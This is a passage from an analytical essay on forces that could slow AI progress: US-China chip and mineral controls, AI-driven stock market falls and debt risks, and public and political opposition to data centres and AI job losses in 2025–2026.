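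Both countries are also trying to end the dependence that sustains the truce. Trump said in November that the United States would have all the rare earths it needed in ten months, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. That looks optimistic for an industry that has to build refineries. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says in The Business Times that China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. If the United States ends its dependence first, China will have a reason to use its mineral leverage before losing it. A declining state may consider a preventive attack for the same reason, though an embargo is a far smaller step than a war. China's June controls covered MP Materials, which operates the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, so China may already be trying to slow American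 efforts to end that dependence.

### What the controls did to AI supply

Good measurements of the effect on chip output or AI training are scarce. The clearest visible effect of the American controls is that chips and the demand for them moved to Southeast Asia, where importers bought processors that Chinese companies could not and rented the computing power to China. Some chips probably also went to China illegally.

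Before the rental rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by The Business Times, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Losing all the rented share would leave China with about two thirds of its computing power. At half an order of magnitude of growth a year, the rate in Davidson's simplest calculation, that loss would set China back by about four months. Losing the smuggled chips as well would set it back by a little over five. On these figures, a strictly enforced rental rule would be a shock to Chinese AI.

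The actual delay is likely to be shorter. Chinese companies can still use data centres inside the United States. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed, and data centres can apply for licences. The calculation also assumes that every use of computing power shrinks equally, but a company short of chips would probably protect its most important training run.

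American rules require a data centre to have a licence if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a threshold low enough to affect serious AI work. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, or 16,000 TPP, so the limit is about 750 H100s, the figure also given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 similar chips, nearly three times as many.

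National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The deadline is 17 February 2027, so the rule had barely begun to take effect by December 2026. Investors expected it to matter, and shares in two Chinese AI developers fell by more than 6 percent the day after the announcement.

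Delaying China would also not necessarily delay the most advanced AI. If American laboratories rent the chips that Chinese companies have to give up, the leading projects could speed up a little. The gap between the two countries would then widen, which could strengthen China's motive for sabotage.

There is even less evidence that Chinese mineral controls have slowed AI. The rare-earth restrictions threatened technology supply chains, among others, but a threat to the electronics industry in general is weak evidence that any particular training run was affected. China suspended its broadest controls before companies had been subject to them for long.

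### Pushing the rival to build its own

Huang argued that export controls had failed, and Nvidia says that critics of its chip sales to China are helping foreign competitors. They argue that Chinese AI companies would otherwise buy American chips, so cutting them off gives China's own chipmakers customers and money. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but share prices reported by The Business Times offer some support for it. When the rental rule sent shares in AI developers down, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9 percent.

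China was trying to replace American technology before the rental rule, so the controls can account for only part of that effort. Wong says that China's timeline has accelerated but not changed. American rules are also meant to block Chinese substitutes. The controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory make it harder for Chinese factories to produce good AI chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the bureau warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American law.

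The effect of chip controls on a takeoff depends on when the takeoff starts and how long it lasts. A new chip plant takes years to build and equip, so controls imposed at the start of an eighteen-month takeoff would deprive China of computing power throughout, and Chinese replacements would arrive too late. If the takeoff lasts five years or starts late, Chinese factories could make up much of the loss, and the United States would have given up its leverage for a temporary delay. Mineral controls also lose force over time. China gets the most from them in the first months, before American refineries open and while its customers are still using up their stocks.

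## Market panics set off by AI news, good or bad

A market crash, unlike most export controls, comes with no stated reason, so investigators have to infer its cause from its timing and from which shares fell. AI news can give investors at least three reasons to sell, two of which involve AI doing better than they expected.

### Three reasons to sell

A share is worth what buyers expect the company to earn, discounted at the return they could get elsewhere. Share prices matter for a takeoff because they affect the cost of capital, which is the return investors demand before they will fund a company. Suppose a data-centre builder needs $10 billion. It has to issue 100 million new shares at a price of $100, or 200 million at $50. At the lower price, a larger portion of future profit goes to the new shareholders, so the existing owners may prefer that the company build less. Lenders also watch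 the share price, because it indicates how much the company is worth relative to its debts. If money becomes too expensive, the company orders fewer chips, and some months later it has less computing power than it had planned.

Investors may sell because AI progress turns out cheaper than expected. If a laboratory trains a good model on a tenth of the usual number of chips, shareholders in chipmakers, power companies and data-centre builders may decide they have overestimated demand. Suppliers of computing power then have to pay more for capital. But the same discovery makes every existing chip more useful. If software became ten times as efficient and spending halved, effective compute would still rise fivefold by Davidson's formula.

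Markets can also panic when AI progress is stronger than expected. Investors then sell shares in companies whose products AI could replace, such as software firms and legal publishers. They can also sell shares in banks that hold the mortgages of workers whose jobs AI threatens. The cost of capital rises for the threatened firms and may fall for AI laboratories, whose expected profits have risen. The supply of computing power suffers only indirectly, for example if a fund that lent heavily to software companies takes losses and stops lending to data centres.

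A panic can also start if AI progress, or the profits from it, disappoint after companies have borrowed for the build-out. Shareholders and lenders across the industry then sell at the same time, and capital becomes more expensive for everyone who buys chips. No jump in software quality offsets the higher cost of capital, so this kind of panic does the most damage to compute.

The fear of replacement should grow as AI becomes more capable and releases come faster, while the fear of disappointment grows when progress slows after a fast period, because companies borrowed on the assumption that the fast progress would continue. If a technical obstacle held up a laboratory for six months, it could therefore set off a crash that delayed the laboratory for longer. A hazard rate that depends only on the level and speed of AI would leave out this risk, which comes from a change in speed.

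### DeepSeek in January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning model then on sale. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model R1 was built on, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded salaries, earlier experiments and buying the chips, but many investors compared it with the tens of billions of dollars that American companies were spending. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17 percent, losing about $590 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 3 percent, and the main index of chip shares fell about 9 percent.

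There is good evidence that news of cheaper AI caused the sell-off. Investors had bought shares in the power companies Constellation and Vistra because data centres need electricity, and those shares fell by about a fifth or more. Shares in Apple, Meta and Salesforce, which stood to gain from cheaper models, rose. A scare about interest rates or about technology in general would not have produced this split. The timing is a little odd, since DeepSeek's R1 model had been public for a week and its cost figure for about a month. Most investors seem to have noticed only when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

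AI progress triggered the fall, which would not have happened that Monday if DeepSeek had needed another year. But the fall did not slow AI down. Nvidia regained about 9 percent the next day. Within a fortnight, Alphabet announced capital spending of about $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. Their managers evidently thought people would find more uses for cheaper AI. Even a large fall in share prices doesn't count as a shock if it leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged.

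### Software shares in February 2026

On 30 January 2026 Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an agent that does office work on a user's computer. One reviewed contracts and did other routine legal tasks. On 3 February Thomson Reuters fell about 16 percent and LegalZoom about 20 percent, and the European publishers RELX and Wolters Kluwer each fell more than 10 percent. Bloomberg put that day's losses in software, financial services and asset management at about $285 billion. On 23 February IBM fell 13 percent, its worst day in more than 25 years, after Anthropic wrote that Claude could help companies modernise programs written in COBOL. Many of IBM's mainframe customers still depend on that old programming language.

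Both times investors sold the companies whose business overlapped with the new product, which is strong evidence of a link. But a few plug-ins for an existing model seem unlikely to justify a $285 billion loss on their own. Software shares had been sliding for weeks, and the releases probably gave investors a concrete example of something they already feared. IBM's fall also came just after the firm Citrini Research published a widely shared essay imagining an economic crisis in 2028 caused by AI job losses. Slower AI progress would very likely have postponed the falls, but the releases themselves may have affected little beyond their timing.

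Shares in Ares and Blue Owl, which manage private loans to software companies among others, fell too. A fear of replacement could spread through such lenders to the funding of data centres, but there is little sign that it did. By 5 February Alphabet had announced plans to spend about $180 billion in 2026 and Amazon about $200 billion, both much more than in 2025.

Famous market falls are a biased sample because releases that didn't move prices are usually forgotten. Event studies reduce this problem by comparing how prices moved after an announcement with how they would normally have moved. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) compared firms by whether their staff did work that language models could help with or replace. After the release of ChatGPT, the more exposed firms earned daily returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the less exposed ones.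 Investors on average treated exposure as good news, although results varied widely within industries. By February 2026, however, investors in software and legal publishing saw exposure as a threat. The same kind of news can therefore go from raising share prices to lowering them as AI moves from helping with a product to replacing it.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term government and corporate yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, so on average capability news made borrowing slightly cheaper. The sample is small and comes from a time when AI companies borrowed little, so we can't infer from it how lenders would react to a release that threatened their own loans.

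### The rout of November 2026

The sell-off began after companies reported good results. In late October Alphabet reported that its cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell 12.3 percent in a day, losing about $500 billion in value, according to the German investor analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Amazon reported its fastest cloud growth in nearly five years, but its shares fell about 7 percent after hours because its investments over twelve months had exceeded its operating cash by $42.4 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure that year.

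The first crash came on Thursday 5 November, two days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Nvidia fell 9.3 percent to $4.39 trillion, down from a record $5.78 trillion on 6 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. The Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent and the main index of chip shares about 12 percent. The next day South Korea's Kospi index fell more than 6 percent and Japan's Nikkei 5.9 percent.

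On 8 November Nvidia's board said it was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and on 12 November he resigned (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending*, 2026). A few days later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, but investors kept selling.

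Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering to date. It sold them at $83, and they reached $115.10 that afternoon. On 20 November they closed at $88.91. Nvidia fell 14 percent that day, touching $124.50, its lowest price in a year, and the Nasdaq fell 5.3 percent. Since 6 October, Nvidia had fallen 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq 17.9 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 11.6 percent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

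On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, and Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in market value, its largest one-day percentage rise in 23 years. By the morning of 25 November it had lost much of that, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. The US government had meanwhile proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners and blacklisted Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

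Prices then partly recovered. On 1 December the S&P 500 closed 5.3 percent below its October record, according to HeadTopics' *US Stocks Rise as Nvidia and AI Shares Extend Recovery*. Nvidia was still about 34 percent below its record, and Anthropic had climbed back to $110.76. But on 4 December technology shares fell again on renewed worries about AI, according to the dpa-AFX market report *Aktien New York Schluss* (2026).

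### What the November sellers were reacting to

Journalists and analysts blamed the rout on interest rates, debt, the elections, weak forecasts, Huang, an accounting investigation at Nvidia, tariffs and export controls. None of them blamed a particular AI model for being too good or for failing.

Several of these causes have little to do with AI progress. Qualcomm helped start the fall on 5 November after disappointing investors with its smartphone chip sales. The US Federal Reserve was raising interest rates to curb inflation, which war in the Middle East had worsened by pushing up energy prices. The economist Krishna Guha, quoted by IBTimes Australia, thought the stress in AI shares was "not mostly due to the Fed" but that the timing was no coincidence.

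Huang's troubles mattered a great deal to Nvidia, as the jump on his return shows, but they can't explain the start of the rout. Nvidia had lost about $1.4 trillion by 5 November, three days before the board announced its investigation, and this was half of its total loss by 20 November. The Nasdaq had also suffered more than half of its eventual fall by 5 November.

The size of the build-out fits the evidence better. Alphabet's shares fell before the elections and the scandal, after results showed demand growing very fast. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that only 16 percent of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) reports that investors worried on 5 November that companies would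 add debt faster than revenue and that states would restrict data centres. Higher interest rates and state restrictions would have done little harm to a company with modest building plans.

AI borrowing may have contributed to the rise in interest rates. The Bank of England thinks this borrowing could be large enough to push up real rates worldwide, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

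A crash caused by disappointed investors is capability-triggered only if earlier rapid progress attracted their money. That seems to be largely what happened here, because growing AI revenue encouraged the spending. So AI progress is probably partly responsible for how far prices could fall, while interest rates, politics and a scandal had more to do with when they fell. This is a rough judgement, since nobody has yet separated the causes statistically.

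Investors reacted more directly to AI capability on 1 December, when Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical way to crack mathematical problems used in encryption, though nobody can currently exploit it. Anthropic's shares fell more than 4 percent, then recovered to finish 4 percent higher. One afternoon is weak evidence, especially when most AI shares were rising anyway, but the reaction was small compared with how investors had just responded to spending plans.

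### How debt turns a fall into a crisis

Shareholders who own their shares outright can wait for prices to recover, but borrowers may not be able to. A hypothetical data-centre company, Alder, owns chips and buildings worth $10 billion and owes $8 billion. Its loan agreement caps its debt at 80 percent of the value of its assets. Then investors lose confidence in AI, the rent for computing power drops, and Alder's chips lose value.

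| | At the start | Assets lose 10% | Assets lose another 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | $10.0bn | $9.0bn | $8.1bn |
| Debt | $8.0bn | $8.0bn | $8.0bn |
| Owners' equity | $2.0bn | $1.0bn | $0.1bn |
| Debt as a share of assets | 80% | 89% | 99% |
| Sales needed to return to 80% | none | $4.0bn | $7.6bn |

The first 10 percent fall wipes out half of the owners' equity. To satisfy its lenders, Alder has to sell $4 billion of assets to repay debt, which leaves it with $5 billion of assets and $4 billion of debt. If other companies are selling chips at the same time, prices fall again, and Alder would have to sell nearly everything. A competitor with the same assets and only $2 billion of debt would still be at 25 percent after both falls and wouldn't need to sell anything.

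Alder could instead ask investors for $0.8 billion of new equity after the first fall. Its existing equity is worth only $1 billion by then, so the new investors would want about 44 percent of the company.

Higher interest rates hurt Alder even if its assets keep their value. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year before interest. At 7 percent, it pays $560 million in interest and has $440 million left to buy chips. If it has to refinance the whole debt at 10 percent, it pays $800 million and has $200 million left. Its budget for new chips falls by more than half, even though it hasn't lost any customers.

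If Alder went bankrupt and had to sell its chips, the buyer might rent them out for less, which could help a laboratory that needs computing power this month. The damage from a credit crisis would come later, because companies would build fewer data centres. Like a blockade, a credit crisis would therefore disrupt a five-year takeoff much more than a six-month one.

AI companies invest in their own customers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) counted 14 public deals since 2023 in which investors, mainly the large cloud companies, put about $300 billion of equity into financially weaker AI firms, alongside $650 billion of debt. In return, the investors received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue, according to Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish account of the fund's October report. Critics call this circular financing. If the customer fails, the investor loses both its stake and the sales,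 and if the investor's shares fall, it has less to invest in the customer.

Investors in AI shares borrow as well. The IMF's example is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund founded by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In July 2026 the fund made losses on concentrated AI positions it had bought with borrowed money, and it had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral. The Bank of England concluded that such sales amplified July's fall in AI shares but did not spill over into core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*.

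### Warnings from central banks and the IMF

Official concern shifted from share prices to debt over about a year. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, had taken some comfort from the fact that equity paid for most of the boom, so that a fall need not spread to the financial system. Two months later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half of it coming from outside financing, mostly debt. By October 2026 hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, accounted for 10 percent of the world's investment-grade bond issuance, up from under 1 percent in 2024, according to the IMF. (Investment-grade bonds are those that rating agencies consider relatively safe.)

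The IMF named an AI-driven correction as one of three main risks to markets, and gave two possible causes. According to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*, it saw "growing evidence" that AI might need less investment than planned, which was also the worry about DeepSeek, or that the economic gains might be smaller than expected. The IMF also ran a stress test in which an AI slowdown and fragile bond markets cause a downturn. Most banks had enough capital, but banks holding 22 percent of global banking assets were weak, up from 18 percent in the 2025 test, according to MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

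In July the Bank of England had estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could cut British GDP by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). The Bank's report of 26 November came a few days after the worst of the rout. By then the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, and some private lenders had become choosier about data-centre deals. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) quotes the Bank's view that trouble at one firm can affect financing for similar projects. The European Central Bank said in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes it hard to gauge the real demand for AI.

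Officials did not treat November as a financial crisis. The Bank of England found limited spillovers to other markets and, in the same report, proposed loosening British banks' capital requirements, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. These institutions also describe what could go wrong without saying how likely it is, so their warnings can't be used to estimate a hazard rate.

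Central banks often cut interest rates in past crashes, but this time they had less room to do so. American inflation was 3.8 percent in October, and on 1 December traders saw nearly a 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Some Fed policymakers had floated a half-point rise, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

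### Whether the large companies cut their plans

By early December none of the large companies had publicly cut its spending plans in response to the rout. Microsoft had trimmed its forecast, but before 5 November. The published plans mostly date from October, so they are weak evidence of what managers now intend. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) lists about $220 billion for Amazon in 2026, $195–205 billion for Alphabet and $135–145 billion for Meta. Amazon had also said it would spend considerably more in 2027.

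Morgan Stanley kept its forecast that hyperscalers would spend $3.4 trillion in 2028 and 2029 combined. However, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*, it pushed back a fifth of the data-centre capacity it had expected in 2028 until 2029, citing the elections. It made the spending forecast on 11 November, nine days before share prices reached their low. Investment banks also earn fees from financing such projects. Fund managers were less confident, and 52 percent of those in the Bank of America survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

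Lenders had become choosier, but the strongest companies could still borrow. SpaceX arranged $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips in the same week that prices reached their low. On 1 December Amazon said it was seeking $13 billion from bonds that convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

The largest companies could also keep building if lenders stopped lending. PYMNTS found that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. If they could spend only the cash from their combined operations, they would spend about 14 percent less. Even if their total computing power fell by that much, the delay would be just under seven weeks at Davidson's rate of half an order of magnitude a year.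 The delay would be shorter at first, because a spending cut reduces new purchases but leaves existing chips in place.

A closed credit market would hit other builders much harder than those five companies, which are the best protected. EconoTimes reports that shares in Nebius and Iren, two smaller companies that rent out computing power, had fallen more than 35 percent in the sell-off by 20 November. A laboratory that rents from such companies, or depends on investors to cover its losses, could lose far more than seven weeks.

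## Job losses, data centres and public opposition

On 3 November 2026, two days before the first crash, American voters elected several governors who had promised to pause data centre construction. Nervous investors can make a data centre more expensive, but a governor can sometimes stop it by withholding a permit. Public anger leads to that outcome only if several conditions are met.

Public opposition requires people who suffer or fear harm and a visible target for them to blame. It also requires a group that can act for them and a *veto point*, a stage at which somebody can refuse.

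| Opponents | Harm or fear | Target | Group | Veto point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers in 2023 | Replacement by AI | Studios | Union | Strike |
| Graduates whom firms don't hire | No first job | Unclear | None | Elections |
| Neighbours of a data centre | Power bills, water, noise | The site | Local campaign | Planning board, state permit, local vote |
| People who fear superintelligence | Loss of human control | A few laboratories | Small campaign groups | National legislature |

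Because every condition is necessary, the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data centre has an 80 percent chance of alarming its neighbours. Alarmed neighbours have a 90 percent chance of blaming the site, then a 50 percent chance of organising, then a 50 percent chance of finding a board that will refuse the project, so they stop it 18 percent of the time. If the same four chances for unemployed graduates are 50, 30, 10 and 20 percent, they stop something 0.3 percent of the time, though a lost career may matter more to them than a power bill does to the neighbours.

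Public opposition should follow data-centre construction and workplace use of AI more closely than it follows AI capability, because neighbours notice a new data centre and workers notice when their employer starts using AI.

State bills on data centres and other large power users rose from 57 in 2024 to 445 by November 2026, according to Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026). The timing is only weak evidence that construction drives the opposition, because AI also became more capable while construction boomed. Geography is a better test, because people in every state can use the same models. Ohio, which has more than 250 data centres, held 21 of the 41 local votes on restricting them in November. However, Virginia and Texas, the two largest markets, are not among the ten states with such votes in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Besides having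 data centres to oppose, opponents need a political means of blocking them, and in Texas they used the governor's race.

AI progress is still an indirect cause, since companies would build far fewer data centres if AI had stalled. But in a fast takeoff, further progress might not lead to much more construction, because the steep last months of a path like Gan's are too short to build many data centres.

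### Jobs

There is suggestive evidence that AI has cost young workers jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work AI can do. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They also found that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14 percent less often than in 2022, but that result was only just statistically significant.

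Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found even smaller effects in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They linked surveys of Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. These findings are compatible, because the average over all workers can change little even when entry-level hiring falls. The Danish data also predate most AI agents, and some of the American fall may come from higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

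If firms mainly cut jobs by not hiring, the people harmed are hard to organise because they have no employer to strike against and usually no union. Hollywood writers, by contrast, struck in May 2023, when AI had replaced hardly any of them. They struck then, five months after ChatGPT's release, because their contract had expired, and pay mattered to them at least as much as AI. After 148 days they won a rule that studios can't make them use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. Film actors, and later video game performers, also struck and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of themselves. East Coast dockworkers won limits on port automation after a three-day strike in October 2024.

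Legislators have restricted AI at work too. Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy in August 2025. Two months later, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying mainly on software to discipline or fire people.

None of these strikes, contracts or laws appears to have slowed frontier development. They restrict what a studio, a port or a clinic may do with AI, but a laboratory can keep training models even if it loses those customers. The workers with the most power over training are probably the electricians and construction workers who build data centres, but the boom gives them jobs. Amy Acton, the incoming governor of Ohio, made union labour one of her conditions for allowing new data centres.

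### Data centres

Polls show broad opposition to data centres, though the results depend on the question. About three quarters of voters in the AP Voter Poll opposed building a new data centre in their community, according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. In a Pew Research Center survey, six in ten adults said they would not be comfortable with a new one in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Polling cited by Morning Energy shows that support for a nearby data centre fell from 43 to 21 percent in a year.

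Fewer people vote on the issue. About a quarter of voters told the AP poll that AI data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, well below the shares who put great weight on corruption or the cost of living. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a "major" or crucial factor, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Because NBC combined the two topics and included "major" answers, the AP figure is the better guide to how many votes a candidate might lose over a data centre.

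When data centres are put to a direct vote, opponents nearly always win. In November, restrictions passed in 44 of the 45 local referendums with complete counts. Not counting these new restrictions, the United States already had 372 moratoria and 43 permanent bans, according to figures from the firm Interconnected Capital cited in Sunnucks's *Blue blowout*.

Most of these bans don't delay any projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the delayed capacity at 2.3 gigawatts (GW), compared with 38 GW expected to open in 2027. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, similarly estimates that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in areas with local restrictions faced delay. Most of the rest already had legal protection or didn't need the relevant approval until after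 the pause would end.

Individual projects have suffered more. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a large campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company financially when events outside its control disrupt a contract. According to The Week's *Data centers*, Google also halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Yet American data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

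### The Texas pause

Texas was the first big test of a veto point covering a whole market. On 3 August 2026 its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, halted its first group study of large users the same day, and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power.

The build-out had provoked this. ERCOT's queue of large new customers had grown from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 474 GW in June 2026, more than five times the state's record demand, and data centres made up about 90 percent of it. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) explains that much of that demand was not real, because developers apply for several sites at once, often without a customer. McEntush works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, but ERCOT's own review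 supports him. In September it excluded 373 projects, with a combined demand of 302 GW, from the study, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Politicians were therefore partly reacting to projects that nobody would have built. Abbott was also seeking re-election against a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who attacked him for welcoming the industry.

The August order did not stop environmental permits, so a developer with its own gas plant could carry on. About half of the data-centre capacity planned in Texas is at sites that would generate at least some of their own power. Abbott closed this gap on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centres until ERCOT finished its audit.

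Permits resumed in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott lost the election. SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. No end to the grid pause had been announced by 28 November, and regulators were due to discuss the audit on 17 December. In the meantime, only projects with their own power could move ahead.

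### What the midterms changed

In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada. According to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), 35 percent of the governors elected supported bans or moratoria on data centres, and another 59 percent wanted regulation or conditions.

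Investors feared a much larger interruption than these results have caused so far. In *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, Doan, Ford and Eckhouse reported that half of proposed additions nationwide could face stricter scrutiny, and quoted an analyst who thought 13 GW in Texas was at immediate risk. *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's leaders discussed resetting expectations for the next year's construction. These fears contributed to the fall in AI shares that week.

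The frightening figures mostly count everything planned in a state, whether or not its governor could stop it. The estimates shrink as the question becomes more specific:

| What the estimate counts | Share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Announced for 2027–2030 in states that Democratic governors will lead | 77% |
| Planned in states whose governor has promised or imposed a pause | 41% |
| Expected to open, but still in need of approval | 16% |
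| Expected for 2027–2030, and delayed by a new Texas pause | about 2.5% |

The second figure comes from Thomas's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (2026). The others are taken or derived from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The two sources' totals differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

The election had not changed any permit rules by early December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised to halt new approvals until the legislature protects residents. But she told Fox News she doesn't think she can stop projects already approved, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. Republicans still control the Texas Senate, so ending her pause will require a deal. One bill, which a majority of senators have signed as joint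 authors, would introduce new rules in September 2027.

Rystad Energy estimates that a pause until then would delay about 3 GW of the 121 GW it expects nationwide in four years. If the pauses lasted another year, the country would have about 170 GW instead of 177 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2029. Losing that share of computing power would set AI back by just under two weeks at Davidson's growth rate, so the pauses would barely count as a shock.

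Barkin and colleagues see more danger in 2028. Most of the 62 GW they expect the United States to add that year has not begun construction, while about three quarters of the 2027 capacity in their top 20 states was already being built before the election. Close to 30 percent of the 2028 total is in Texas. On either forecast, the backlash of 2026 comes too late to have much effect on a takeoff in 2027, but it could affect one that runs to 2030.

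Politicians can change their positions on data centres much faster than they can change the rules. When New Mexico legislators proposed a statewide data centre moratorium in July 2026, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By September, Deb Haaland, then a candidate for governor and now governor-elect, had adopted the proposal. She plans to order a pause on her first day in office, and legislators are discussing an 18-month pause.

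### Ways around a veto

A developer refused in one state can try another. The analyst quoted by Doan and colleagues expects Texas projects with neither power nor permits to go to "Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Morning Energy expects developers to pursue more sites at once because fewer will succeed. This would protect the companies but could fill the queues with more of the imaginary projects that alarmed Texas.

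Data centres can bypass the grid operator by building power plants on site, but a governor may still be able to block those plants. Gas plants need air permits, which an office under the governor often issues. The September order in Texas used this power over permits.

Companies can get around more obstacles by spending money. Morning Energy estimates that leaving delivered chips without power for a year costs $8.4–14.7 million per megawatt, so the owner of an idle 100-megawatt site would lose roughly $1 billion. A company facing that loss will readily pay for grid upgrades or cheaper electricity for its neighbours. Most of the winning candidates asked for payments like these rather than an end to construction. Virginia will require large electricity users to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. The leading laboratories and their partners can probably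 afford this, but speculative developers may not be able to, so the rules could stop many proposed data centres without greatly reducing the computing power available for frontier AI.

### Fear of superintelligence

People who fear the technology itself can react within days of a new model's release, without waiting for a data centre to be built. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In October 2025 the institute organised a broader statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

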